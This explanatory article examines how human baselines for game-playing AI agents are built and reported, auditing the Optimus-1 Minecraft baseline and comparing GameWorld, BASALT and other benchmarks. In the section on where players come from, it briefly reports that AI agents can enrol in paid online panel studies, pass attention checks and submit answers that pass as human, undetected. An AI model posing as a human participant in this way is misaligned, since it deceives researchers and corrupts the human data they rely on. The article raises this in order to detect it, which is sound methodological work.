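# Human baselines for game-playing AI agents: recruiting players, setting the task and averaging the results

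## What a human baseline is and what it is for

A human baseline is a score that people reached on the tasks a game-playing AI agent has to do, which researchers compare with the agent's score. An agent is an AI system that observes a game and chooses actions in it, together with any tools it acts through. When a paper describes an agent as playing at or near human level, the description is usually based on such a comparison. Some studies use as few as two human volunteers, paid or unpaid, and others use about a hundred.

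Some games need no baseline, because the agent can play a person directly. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews the famous matches. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. The results compared the agents with people directly, although people still argued over the terms. Kasparov, for example, thought he should have had Deep Blue's earlier games to study beforehand. In many video games, the player does the task alone, such as building a house in Minecraft or clearing a level of a puzzle game. The person and the agent then have to do the task separately, and somebody has to decide what counts as the same task for both.

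### How researchers test an agent in a game

The test is a repeated exchange between the agent and the game. In *GameWorld*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) run agents on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, from Minesweeper to a Minecraft clone. At each step the agent receives an observation of what the game currently shows, here a screenshot, and responds with an action, such as a key press or a click. The software carries out the action, checks the state of the game against the goal, and takes the next screenshot. The documentation of MineRL, a research environment built on Minecraft, describes the same exchange, in which the agent submits an action and receives an observation, a reward and a flag that marks whether play has ended.

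How much happens in a step depends on the game, so a hundred steps in one game may have little in common with a hundred in another. MineRL runs at 20 steps a second, and in the recordings used for *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), each action includes all the key presses and mouse movements made in that twentieth of a second. In the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, nothing moves until the player acts, so a single action may follow a minute of thought. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) counts only inputs to the game, not reasoning.

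An attempt is one play of one task, from its starting state until success, failure or the limit. The limit may be a length of time or an action budget, which is the maximum number of actions a player may take. GameWorld's budget is 100 actions, or about 20 to 50 seconds of game time, since each action usually lasts 200 to 500 milliseconds. FindCave, a Minecraft task from the benchmark in *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), stops after 3,600 steps, or three minutes. Failure also needs a definition, because losing the game may not end the attempt. In GameWorld, an agent that loses all its lives restarts the game and continues with its remaining actions.

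Many games also generate their worlds from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same world. One seed may start the player beside a cave, which makes FindCave trivial, while another starts the player in the middle of a wide plain. Careful studies use several fixed seeds. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used 50 Minecraft tasks with 15 seeds each, or 750 different starts.

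The result of such a test is usually a success rate, the share of attempts that reach the task's goal. The best agent in GameWorld, which ran on Google's since superseded Gemini 3 Flash, had a success rate of 21.2%, or 36 of the 170 tasks. That rate could come from a weak agent or from a set of tasks that nobody can finish in 100 actions. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) likewise point out that a reader cannot interpret a model's 60% score on a benchmark without something to compare it with.

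Ouyang and colleagues had two computer science students do the tasks with the same 100 actions. One had never seen the games and finished 94 tasks (55.3%). The other had studied the rules and practised the controls beforehand, and finished 131 (77.1%). A score of 21.2% is therefore low, since even a newcomer managed more than half of the tasks. Even the practised student failed 39 tasks, so an agent that scored 80% would have outperformed both students.

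### Baseline players, demonstrators and judges

People do other work in game research that is easy to mistake for a baseline. Some record demonstrations, which are examples of play for an agent to learn from. Others are judges who watch and rate recorded play, and they need not play the game themselves.

BASALT, a Minecraft benchmark that began as a competition, used people in all of these roles. Its four main tasks are to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, put a pair of farm animals in a pen, and build a house in the style of the surrounding village. None of them has a built-in score, because it is very hard to write a program that recognises a house in the right style. Milani and colleagues supplied 13,928 videos (361 hours) of people doing the tasks as training data. They also hired 65 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, to make 3,049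 comparisons, each time watching videos of two players and choosing the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill, which estimates skill from wins and losses much as chess ratings do, turned those choices into scores.

The human baseline in that study is something else again. It consists of two experts, both of them authors of the paper, whose videos went into the same comparisons as the agents' videos. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, list the results for the 2022 competition: 2.43 and 2.17 for the two experts, 0.73 for the winning agent and −1.35 for an agent that acted at random. (Random play is a common second mark. It shows what a player scores with no skill whatever.)

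The demonstrations' 95% success rate is not a suitable human baseline. One reason is that the contractors who recorded them had experience of Minecraft. A more serious problem is that a recording counted as a success whenever the player ended it manually instead of dying or running out of time, regardless of the waterfall's quality.

The same people can supply both training data and a baseline. The SIMA Team trained its agent largely on recordings of human play, and it collected five human ratings for each video where no program could check the result. For the baseline, people played the evaluation tasks. In the games that the agent had trained on, these people had also helped record the training data. Their new play counts as a baseline because they did the same tasks as the agent, under similar conditions, and were scored on the same measure.

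### Three questions, three marks

A baseline can answer the question of whether people can do a task at all, or of how well typical people do it, or of how well skilled people do it. The answers may lie far apart even when they come from the same data. Take an invented case, in which five players each make ten attempts at one Minecraft task, all on the same ten seeds:

| Player | Experience | Successes in ten attempts |
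|---|---|---|
| A | plays every week | 9 |
| B | played for a year, some time ago | 5 |
| C | plays other games | 4 |
| D | plays other games, rarely | 2 |
| E | has never steered a character with a mouse | 0 |

Four of the five players succeeded at least once, so a study that reports the share of tasks people can solve would count this task as solved and score it 100%. The typical success rate is 40%, whether measured across all players (20 successes in 50 attempts) or by the middle player, C (four in ten). The success rate for skilled play is player A's 90%.

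Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts. It does better than the typical player and much worse than the skilled one. Its 60% can't be meaningfully compared with the 100% figure, which shows only that somebody completed the task at least once. An agent that succeeded once in ten attempts would also score 100% by that measure. The typical mark also depends heavily on player E. Without E, it rises to 50% (20 of 40), which moves an agent at 45% from above the human average to below it.

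Real studies show the same kind of gap. In *ARCANA* (2026), a set of 200 reasoning puzzles, people solved 68.96% on average, while 96% of the puzzles had at least two solvers. The second figure is higher because different people solve different puzzles. It also depends on who is in the group. For example, one puzzle requires Kepler's second law of planetary motion, and only one of six participants was familiar with it. ARC-AGI-3 has separate rules for admitting a game, which at least two of ten first-time players must finish, and for setting the standard that agents have to meet.

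*AI GameStore* (2026) uses the median human score as its baseline for typical play, and the leading models of the time reached less than 10% of it. The ceiling for skilled play can be very high. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that the median human world record is about 4,400% on a scale where the usual Atari baseline is 100%.

Often the choice of mark changes only the size of the gap. In *GameWorld* the best agent trails the newcomer by 34 percentage points and the practised student by 56, and is behind in both cases. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, have a closer contest, on 20 text games whose hidden rules the player must discover over repeated rounds. Their best agent is Claude Opus 5.5 in a harness called OpenCode (a harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its notes and sends its actions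 to the game). Its peak scores average 80.1. Here is the human side:

| Human mark | Average peak score | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Top three | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| Top five | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| Best agent, for comparison | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that top-performing people reach higher peak scores than the agents. This is true of the top scorer but not of the top three taken together. Averaged over all rounds, the agent scores higher than every human group in the table.

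### The choices that fix the number

Researchers first choose a reference population, the group of people the baseline should represent, and then recruit players from it. The SIMA Team used experienced players for the games its agent had trained on. For Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, which were new to the agent, it recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. Both groups are labelled "human" in the results, although they represent different populations. A poor choice of players can't be corrected later, because no method of averaging newcomers' scores will produce an estimate of expert play.

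The next part of a baseline is the task conditions, which are what the players know beforehand and the interface they use, meaning what they can see of the game and which controls they have. The SIMA Team gave its newcomers written notes on the controls and basic mechanics, but no help with the tasks themselves. One remaining difference from the agent was that, when a task was a chain of instructions, the people had the whole list from the start, while the agent received each instruction after finishing the one before. This probably helped the people a little, because they could prepare for what came next.

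Human scores also depend on the time limit. The SIMA Team held its players to the agent's time limits, some as short as three seconds, and found that people often ran out of time for reasons such as a moment's inattention or a slow connection. It therefore published human scores both with and without the limit. *VISTA* (2026), which describes the human references of several game benchmarks, reports that *AI GameStore* recruited 106 people online, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. A two-minute score on a game the player has never seen mostly measures how fast they pick it up.

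The last choice is how to combine several people's attempts into one number, such as the mean, the median or the best player's score. Later researchers can make this choice again when they reuse someone else's data. *VISTA* takes its human reference for GameWorld from the newcomer and leaves out the practised student, because the reference is meant to represent first-run play, by someone who has never seen the game before. That reason is sound, but it means the paper gives human performance on GameWorld as 55.3%, when a figure of 77.1% was available from the same study.

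Readers can't check what "human-level" means unless a paper states these choices. Canaan and colleagues go further and argue that no completely fair comparison between a person and an AI system in a game is possible, because the two differ too much in body, mind and circumstances. But they are objecting to the idea that winning a game could show human-level intelligence. A paper that supplies the details can still support a narrower claim, for instance that an agent finished more of these tasks than newcomers did with the same controls and the same 100 actions.

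McCaslin and colleagues list what a report should give: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, how much time and which resources they had, what motivated them, and the statistics with their uncertainty. They wrote the list for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but nearly all of it applies to games. Such lists are fairly new, and researchers have been slow to follow them. In 2022, Cowley, Natter and colleagues wrote in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that machine learning lacked an agreed framework for comparing people with algorithms. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports from a toolkit for testing models that interpret images. Of these, 49 have a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit for its participants.

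## A Minecraft baseline from recruitment to result

*Optimus-1* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents a Minecraft agent of the same name and compares it with ten people. The agent is long out of date, but the human baseline is still a useful case because the paper gives the players' experience, the number of attempts and the pay, where many papers give only a score. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. According to the abstract, the agent achieves "near human-level performance on many tasks".

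Optimus-1 combines two models. GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, receives the game screen and breaks the task into sub-goals such as chopping down a tree or crafting planks. A smaller model, STEVE-1, turns each sub-goal into key presses and mouse movements. GPT-4V also receives a list of every tool and material the task requires, drawn from recipes the agent stored beforehand. At regular intervals, GPT-4V compares the current screen with an earlier one and either continues or makes a new plan.

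### The tasks and the players

The benchmark consists of 67 tasks, each of them a chain of smaller jobs. A Minecraft player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, so even a diamond sword starts with a tree. Every attempt begins with an empty inventory, and one failed link in the chain means that the whole task fails. Li and colleagues sort the tasks into seven groups:

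| Group | Tasks | Example | Average sub-goals | Step limit | Limit in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 10 | wooden axe | 4.6 | 3,600 | 3 |
| Stone | 9 | stone pickaxe | 8.8 | 7,200 | 6 |
| Iron | 16 | iron pickaxe | 12.8 | 12,000 | 10 |
| Gold | 6 | gold ingot | 15.8 | 36,000 | 30 |
| Diamond | 7 | mining a diamond | 15.1 | 36,000 | 30 |
| Redstone | 6 | piston | 17.5 | 36,000 | 30 |
| Armour | 13 | iron helmet | 15.9 | 36,000 | 30 |

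(Redstone is a mineral that players use to build simple machines.)

Li and colleagues raised the chance of diamonds appearing in the deep layers where they occur from the normal 0.0846% to 20%, about 236 times as high, for both the agent and the human players. At the normal rate, a player can dig for a long time without seeing one. The change removes a lot of luck from the comparison, but it also means that neither side's diamond score describes ordinary Minecraft.

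For the baseline, Li and colleagues hired ten volunteers, each with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, and paid them $25 each. They asked every volunteer to play every task ten times "with the same environment and settings", then averaged the ten volunteers' scores. If the study went as described, the volunteers made 100 attempts per task and 6,700 in total. The agent was supposed to play each task at least 30 times on different seeds. Its listed runs range from 26 to 95 per task and total about 3,200, roughly half the human number.

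### The results

The success rates and the average times to complete a task are as follows:

| Group | Human success (%) | Optimus-1 success (%) | Human time (s) | Optimus-1 time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 100.00 | 98.60 | 31.08 | 47.09 |
| Stone | 100.00 | 92.35 | 80.85 | 129.94 |
| Iron | 86.00 | 46.69 | 434.38 | 651.33 |
| Gold | 17.31 | 8.51 | 557.08 | 726.35 |
| Diamond | 16.98 | 11.61 | 744.82 | 1,150.98 |
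| Redstone | 33.27 | 25.02 | 617.89 | 932.50 |
| Armour | 28.48 | 19.47 | 551.30 | 824.53 |

"Near human-level" fairly describes the agent's results in the wood and stone groups, which hold 19 of the 67 tasks and are the easiest in the benchmark, but not in the iron group, the largest, where the agent is 39 percentage points behind. In the remaining four groups the gap is only five to nine points, but people succeed in at most a third of these attempts, which limits how large the gap can be. In gold, one of these four groups, the agent's success rate is half the human rate.

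Li and colleagues also give an overall figure of 36.41% for people and 22.26% for Optimus-1. This figure leaves out wood and stone and gives the other five groups equal weight, regardless of how many tasks each contains. The next-best agent, Jarvis-1, has 16.89%. The paper describes Optimus-1 as closer to human level than its rivals by an average of 5.37%, which is the gap in percentage points between Optimus-1 and Jarvis-1. Optimus-1 is still 14 points below the human figure.

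Readers can't check whether the agent was near human level on *many tasks*, because the human results appear only by group. The agent's results appear task by task, and they vary a lot within a group. In armour, it made the iron helmet in 58% of attempts and the diamond helmet in 2%. If people's results varied in a different pattern, the agent may have matched them on several armour tasks and done much worse on others, which a group average of 28.48% can't show.

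### Hours and pay

How long did the volunteers play? The paper gives no total, and the estimate that follows is the writer's own arithmetic from its figures. Ten attempts at each of 67 tasks make 670 attempts per volunteer. In the gold group, for example, a volunteer has 60 attempts. At a success rate of 17.31%, about 10.4 of them succeed, and at 557 seconds each they take 1.6 hours. The other 49.6 fail. If each failure runs to the 30-minute limit, they take another 24.8 hours. The same calculation for every group gives this:

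| Group | Attempts per volunteer | Hours on successes | Hours on failures, at the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 100 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Stone | 90 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Iron | 160 | 16.6 | 3.7 |
| Gold | 60 | 1.6 | 24.8 |
| Diamond | 70 | 2.5 | 29.1 |
| Redstone | 60 | 3.4 | 20.0 |
| Armour | 130 | 5.7 | 46.5 |
| All | 670 | 32.7 | 124.1 |

If failures took no time at all, a volunteer played for about 33 hours. If every failure ran to the limit, it was about 157 hours, or four full working weeks. The truth must lie somewhere between, since a player can die early, and neither figure includes breaks or the time to load 670 new worlds. For $25, the pay comes to 77 cents an hour at the lower figure and 16 cents at the higher. (Li and colleagues spent about $5,000 on access to GPT-4V, and $250 on all ten people.)

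It is hard to believe that ten people accepted those terms, but there are several innocent explanations. The $25 may have been a payment per session or per day, shortened to "for each volunteer" in a brief appendix. The volunteers may have made fewer than ten attempts at each task, since they are only described as having been asked to make ten. Or they may have ended attempts as soon as they looked lost, which would bring the total down towards 33 hours, though not below it.

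The percentages are some evidence that attempts are missing. Exactly 100 attempts at each of the six gold tasks would make 600, which can't produce the published rate of 17.31%, because 103 successes would be 17.17% and 104 would be 17.33%. The diamond, redstone and armour rates are also impossible with exactly 100 attempts per task. If each volunteer played each task just once, the gold rate still wouldn't fit, because 10 successes in 60 attempts make 16.67% and 11 make 18.33%. Unless four of the seven rates contain misprints, the number of attempts was uneven, or the researchers dropped some attempts or averaged them in a way they don't describe.

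There are also signs that people gave up early on the long tasks. Five of the thirteen armour tasks (the shield and the iron helmet, chestplate, leggings and boots) need no ore rarer than iron. In the iron group, the volunteers succeeded in 86% of attempts within ten minutes. If they had done equally well on these five armour tasks and failed every attempt at the gold and diamond pieces, the armour average would have been 33%, higher than the published 28.48%. So they must have done worse on iron armour than on other iron goods, even though they had thirty minutes instead of ten. Armour does take more iron (eight ingots for a chestplate, against three for a bucket), but twenty extra minutes should have been more than enough to get it.

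The diamond group is just as odd. If 20% means that one block in five at the right depth is a diamond, a player who reaches that depth with an iron pickaxe should find one almost immediately. Most of the volunteers' attempts at iron goods succeeded within ten minutes, yet they completed only 17% of the diamond tasks in thirty. Perhaps they died on the way down or misjudged the depth. Boredom seems at least as likely, since a player could be on attempt number 500 with no stated bonus for succeeding. If so, the human rates in the harder groups are well below what these players could do, and fatigue partly explains the small gaps there.

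### Steps, seconds and limits

Li and colleagues report both steps and seconds, so at MineRL's 20 steps a second each figure can serve as a check on the other. For the human rows in wood, stone, redstone and armour they agree. In the other three groups they don't:

| Group | Human time (s) | Steps at 20 a second | Published steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 434.38 | 8,687.6 | 5,687.60 |
| Gold | 557.08 | 11,141.6 | 13,141.60 |
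| Diamond | 744.82 | 14,896.4 | 16,237.54 |

The iron and gold figures each have one wrong digit, which looks like a typo. The diamond figure is harder to explain.

Correcting the error in the human average for iron tasks changes who was quicker. Optimus-1 averaged 6,018 steps on these tasks, slightly more than the published human average of 5,688 but about 30% fewer than the corrected 8,688. The lower average wouldn't make the agent the better player, because the averages cover only completed attempts. The agent completed fewer than half of its iron attempts, presumably those with iron close by, while people completed 86%, including slower ones on which the agent would have failed.

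The agent's own times are even less reliable. Its average for iron tasks, 651 seconds, is longer than the ten-minute limit, and ten of the sixteen iron tasks have an average above 600 seconds. A clock left running while the game stood still and GPT-4V worked on its answer is unlikely to explain this. For the six redstone tasks, the published time exceeds the number of steps divided by 20 by 500, 600, 500, 100, 700 and 600 seconds, to within about a hundredth of a second, and real waiting times would not come in round hundreds. The piston also appears in another table of the same paper with the same steps and success rate, but with a time 200 seconds shorter. Li and colleagues may have added some flat allowance, though they don't mention one, and it would not explain the difference between the two tables. Until somebody explains these numbers, the time columns can't be used to say how much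 faster people are.

There are also several smaller inconsistencies. The agent's steps on the six redstone tasks average 8,473, but the group table gives 12,710, which is their sum divided by four instead of six. The wood group has ten tasks but results for only nine. Three tasks have fewer than the stated 30 runs. For two of them, the golden hoe and the golden sword, the table lists 27 and 26 runs, but the reported success rate of 3.33% corresponds to one success in 30.

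These problems don't invalidate the agent's success rates. The sixteen individual iron rates do average 46.69%, and the wood, gold and armour rates can be recomputed in the same way. The human rates can't be recomputed because there are no individual results to work from, and their arithmetic already looks doubtful.

Another problem is that Li and colleagues set the step limits from the average number of steps that people need for a task, but don't say which people these were or how the average became a limit. If they were the same ten volunteers, their own pace determined the limit they were later scored under. The wood limit is also almost six times the average human time for a completed task, while the iron limit is only 1.4 times. A rather slow volunteer would therefore fail at iron but finish wood with minutes to spare. This may explain some of the 14% of iron attempts that people failed.

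### What the volunteers knew and saw

The phrase "the same environment and settings" leaves much unspecified. For example, Li and colleagues don't say in the preprint what instructions the volunteers had, whereas the agent's planner received the full list of materials for each task. Anyone who has played Minecraft for 20 hours can make a wooden axe, but the benchmark also asks for a tripwire hook, an activator rail and a smithing table, and a player may never have made any of them. If the volunteers couldn't look up the recipes, part of the human score measures memory for recipes, which the agent did not need.

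It is also unclear how the volunteers crafted items. People normally craft by opening a menu and moving items with the mouse, but Optimus-1 had one action that completed a whole recipe and another for smelting ore. The paper lists the agent's actions beside the human keys, with a dash in the human column for these two. That suggests the volunteers crafted by mouse, although they may have had a special command. The paper isn't consistent about the agent either, as a caption elsewhere describes crafting as a matter of exact mouse movements. In a chain of a dozen or more sub-goals, many of which are crafting, a single action saves time and prevents mouse errors at each crafting step.

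The researchers also gave the agent a night-vision effect, which brightens the picture in the dark. They describe the agent's view as completely consistent with what human players see, and mention the effect two sentences later. It is unclear whether the volunteers had it too. The effect would matter most in the harder groups, where the ore lies underground and the half-hour limit is long enough for night to fall.

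The order of the tasks is also missing, so it is unclear whether a volunteer played the same task ten times in a row or a mixture, and whether the hard groups came last. Even by the lowest estimate, each volunteer played for 33 hours, more than the 20 hours of experience they needed to take part. A volunteer who started with only the minimum would have more than doubled their experience by the end. They would have been much more practised for the later tasks than for the earlier ones, though fatigue could have cancelled the benefit.

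Most of these omissions could only have lowered the human score. If the volunteers had no recipes, one-step crafting or night vision, they were playing a harder game than the agent, and the true gap between them would be wider than the table shows. The order of play could have moved the score either way. One line on each point in the appendix would have settled these questions.

### Later use of the baseline

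In *Optimus-2*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a successor to Optimus-1 on the same 67 tasks and reprinted the earlier paper's human success rates, with credit, without recruiting new players. They truncated the rates to two decimal places instead of rounding, so the 16.98% for diamonds became 0.16. This change is harmless because they truncated Optimus-1's scores too. Optimus-2 scored 0.13 on diamond tasks, compared with 0.16 for humans, and 0.53 on iron tasks, compared with 0.86 for humans.

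*Optimus-2* reprints the human baseline without the times and steps, which also removes the wrong digits. The doubts about the number of attempts, the crafting and the night vision remain, but the reader finds only a row called "Human" and a reference. To learn that the row stands for ten people with an uncertain number of attempts, the reader would have to open the appendix of the older paper. The newer agent has the same night vision and crafting action, so it is unclear in this comparison too whether the people had them.

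The revised version of *Optimus-3*, by Li, Shao and colleagues (2025), keeps the 67 tasks but drops the human row. The agent's rates are slightly higher than before, at 55% on iron tasks and 15% on diamond tasks. Compared with the 2024 volunteers, Optimus-3 would be 31 points behind on iron and two points behind on diamonds. It would be rash to call the diamond result human level, because the reported spread for the agent's score is also two points, and the human score comes from ten people with no measure of spread.

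Li and colleagues also added five new tasks to that paper, in which the agent starts at a random place with a random set of supplies and has to make something from what it has. Optimus-3 succeeded in 60% of these attempts on average, and the older agents in 16% at best. These tasks have no human score, and the old one isn't comparable because the volunteers always started with nothing. Other teams' tasks, such as the more than 800 Minecraft tasks that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) released with *OpenHA*, also lack a comparable human score. Somebody would have to recruit new players to get one for any of these tasks.

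## Who the players are

The ten volunteers who played Minecraft for Optimus-1's human baseline are a sample. The reference population is perhaps everyone with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. If a paper doesn't name its reference population, readers have to guess it from the sample, and the two can differ a lot.

Suppose the reference population for a puzzle game is adults who have never played it. Of these, 30% regularly play other video games and succeed in 60% of attempts, while the other 70% succeed in 30%. The population's success rate is then 39%. If the researchers recruit computer science students, 80% of whom play regularly, the baseline is 54%. An agent that succeeds in 45% of attempts does better than the population but worse than the sample. Researchers who asked about gaming habits can correct for this by giving more weight to the results of people who don't play regularly,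 but only if they recruited some.

### GameWorld's two students

GameWorld has a sample of one person for each of two populations, newcomers and practised players. Ouyang and colleagues also give the two students' success rates by type of game:

| Type of game | Tasks | Newcomer (%) | Practised student (%) | Best agent for that type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 35 | 45.7 | 65.7 | 11.4 |
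| Platformer | 40 | 60.0 | 85.0 | 25.0 |
| Puzzle | 35 | 51.4 | 68.6 | 28.6 |
| Runner | 40 | 60.0 | 82.5 | 32.5 |
| Simulation | 20 | 60.0 | 85.0 | 15.0 |
| All | 170 | 55.3 | 77.1 | 21.2 |

(The agent column takes the best of 18 agents in each row, so the rows don't all describe the same one.)

The study also measures progress, which gives partial credit for getting partway to a target. The newcomer averaged 64.1%, the practised student 82.6% and the best agent 41.9%. That agent reached 38% of the newcomer's level by success rate and 65% by progress, because it often got partway to a target and then ran out of actions or lacked the skill to finish.

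The practised student did better in every type of game, by 17 to 25 percentage points. Practice may not explain the gap, because these are two different people and one may simply be better at games. The study could have separated practice from talent if the newcomer had studied the rules and then played everything again. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes the two scores as illustrative cases that should not be treated as estimates for novices and experts in general. Ouyang and colleagues tested the agents more thoroughly, running four of them through the whole benchmark ten times each, and the standard deviation of the success rate was never more than 1.4 points. The study had only one newcomer, so it is unknown how much scores vary between newcomers.

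The newcomer label is also a little doubtful. According to the paper, this student had no prior exposure to the games, but the 34 games include Tetris, Pac-Man, Minesweeper, 2048 and Wordle. A computer science student has almost certainly come across at least one of these, so presumably only the browser versions and the tasks were new. Already knowing the rules would raise the score, but it doesn't seem to have helped much, since the newcomer scored below average on the puzzle games, which include most of the famous titles.

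The choice between the two students as a baseline hardly mattered when the best agent was far behind both, but it matters now that an agent has finished more tasks than one and fewer than the other. *VISTA* tests a harness that stores every image from the game and lets the model look back at any of them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, it finished 110, 110 and 103 tasks in three runs, an average of 63.3%. All three runs are above the newcomer's 94 tasks and below the practised student's 131. On progress, the agent averaged 79.3%, only three points behind the practised student. The paper reports that the system exceeds "fresh human players" on GameWorld, but the benchmark has only one such player.

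### Where the players come from

The cheapest players are colleagues and students. They are usually young, quick with a keyboard and curious about the result, so in most video games they raise the baseline above what adults in general would score. Authors who play their own benchmark raise it further, because they know what counts as success. (The two experts in the BASALT comparison were in this position.)

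Friends and relatives tend to try harder than strangers, which also raises the score, though some relatives, such as a researcher's parents, may lower it. In multiplayer games, the score also depends on who plays with whom. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used ten such games, including a small form of poker and the cooking game Overcooked. In one, Coin Dilemma, a player gains a point for taking any coin, but the partner loses two points if the coin is the partner's colour. Two friends would probably leave each other's coins alone and so score higher than two equally skilled strangers who didn't trust each other.

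Xu and colleagues had 26 people play all ten games, with the same observations and the same number of games as the agents. On a scale where random play is 0 and the strongest strategy the researchers had is 100, people averaged 62.7 and OpenAI's o3, the best model of the time, averaged 31.4. Even so, o3 beat 12.9% of the human results. Those results can't simply be the players' overall averages, because three of the 26 players would be 11.5% and four would be 15.4%. But if players varied about as much as the results did, a study with a single player would have had roughly a one in eight chance of finding o3 ahead of its human baseline.

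Paid online panels, such as the one *AI GameStore* used, include a wider range of ages and occupations than a university department. But some panel members play on old laptops or slow connections, or while watching television. They probably score lower than students, partly for reasons unrelated to skill.

Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *CogArena* that an AI agent can now sign up for an online panel study, pass the attention checks and hand in answers that look like a person's, and that current methods don't catch it. If agents are among the players, the human baseline partly compares agents with agents. A good agent could raise the baseline score in a puzzle without time pressure, and a slow one would lower it in a fast arcade game. Response times may help to expose agents, since those in CogArena took up to ten times as long as people to respond, but supervised sessions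 are safer.

Players come closest to representing people in general when researchers recruit them from the public without regard to skill, as the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 did. They will usually score lower than students. They still aren't a random sample, because only people who hear about the study and have time for it take part.

Some companies already employ people to record gameplay as training data, and the SIMA Team drew part of its baseline from such players. They have spent many working hours in the games, so they raise the baseline above that of ordinary players. Because the agent is trained on their gameplay, it could reach their score by copying them perfectly, however good or bad they were. Matching them is therefore better evidence of successful imitation than of any particular level of skill.

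Experts give the highest baseline, but they are scarce, and it is unclear who counts as one in games without a ranking system. Chess masters have public ratings. GameWorld calls its practised student an "Expert Player", but someone who had played Tetris or Pac-Man for years might well have done better at those games.

### Screening, pay and effort

Researchers also have to decide which players to turn away and what to pay the rest. GameWorld, VS-Bench and Optimus-1 didn't compare different rules for exclusion or pay, so the sizes of the effects below are judgements, though their direction is easier to work out.

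Requiring a minimum number of hours played raises the baseline because it removes the weakest players. Those who remain can still differ widely in experience, since "at least 20 hours" covers both a person who played for two weekends and one who has played for ten years. If the advertisement states the minimum, some people will exaggerate their hours to get in, which lowers the score. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the number of hours without saying which answer qualifies, and by adding a question that only a real player could answer, such as what a furnace is for. A qualifying round in the game is more reliable, but it selects people by the skill the study measures, so the result describes only people who passed. For a newcomer baseline, screening removes people who know the game, which lowers the score.

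Players select themselves before researchers screen them. People who enjoy games are more likely to answer an advertisement for a gaming study, and people who are doing badly are more likely to leave halfway through. Both raise the baseline. A neutral title such as "computer task" reduces the bias in who answers. Readers need to know how many people started and how many finished to judge the effect of dropouts.

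Flat pay lowers the baseline on long tasks because it rewards giving up. Suppose a study pays $10 for 20 attempts of up to ten minutes each. A player who abandons every attempt after two minutes finishes in 40 minutes and earns $15 an hour. A player who keeps trying until the limit needs 200 minutes and earns $3 an hour. Optimus-1's volunteers received flat pay, and their results on the long tasks look like those of people who stopped early.

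Paying players for each success raises the baseline because it gives them a reason to continue and attracts people who expect to do well. But a bonus of $1 per success works mainly on tasks that players think are possible. If another ten minutes of play has a 10% chance of success, it earns ten cents on average. Hourly pay with a bonus that grows with the task's difficulty would be better. Paying only for success would also be unfair to people who try hard and fail.

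Even well-paid players sometimes make no effort, and including them lowers the baseline. If eight players average 50% and two never touch the controls, the baseline is 40%. Removing the two is reasonable, but the rule for removal has to be based on what players did, such as giving no input for two minutes, and researchers should set it before they look at the results. Removing everyone with a low score would raise the baseline for any game.

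Most claims about human-level play concern ability. For these claims, researchers should pay players for success and keep the sessions short, because an agent doesn't get bored and a baseline from bored players will make it look better than it is. If the baseline should represent what people typically do, there is a case for accepting some lack of effort, since typical people get bored.

### Consent and ethics review

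Players should agree to take part before they start, knowing what the researchers will record and that they can stop at any time. Stopping early affects the score because the missing attempts would seldom have been successful. Suppose a player leaves after six of ten attempts, with three successes. The success rate is 50% if the researchers ignore the missing attempts and 30% if they count them as failures. Ignoring them generally raises the baseline and counting them lowers it, so researchers have to report which they did.

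At many universities, a committee must also approve research on people in advance. It may require breaks, shorter sessions and a minimum rate of pay, all of which reduce fatigue and so raise the baseline a little. It may also restrict the study to adults, which could lower a baseline of regular players by excluding teenagers, some of whom are very good. Protecting the players is reason enough for a review, whatever its effect on the baseline. A committee would probably have questioned the 16 to 77 cents an hour that Optimus-1's volunteers seem to have earned.

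### Baselines for which nobody played

Some studies recruit no players and take their human scores from earlier work. This saves money, and the earlier samples are often larger than the researchers could afford to recruit. The risk is that the earlier players did a different task from the agent.

CogArena has agents do ten psychology experiments in a web browser. Some are games, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. No person has completed these versions of the experiments. Of the 31 human averages that Fernandez and colleagues use to score accuracy, 24 come from data the original researchers released and three from statistics in a published paper. Fernandez and colleagues set the other four themselves.

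The scoring makes the source of these figures important. For each measure, the score is

Φ((x − μ) / σ)

where x is the agent's result, μ and σ are the human mean and standard deviation, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. An agent that equals the human mean gets 0.5. Suppose people in the original study averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the agent also reaches 80%. If the new version is easier and people would average 90% on it, the agent deserves 0.16 instead of 0.5.

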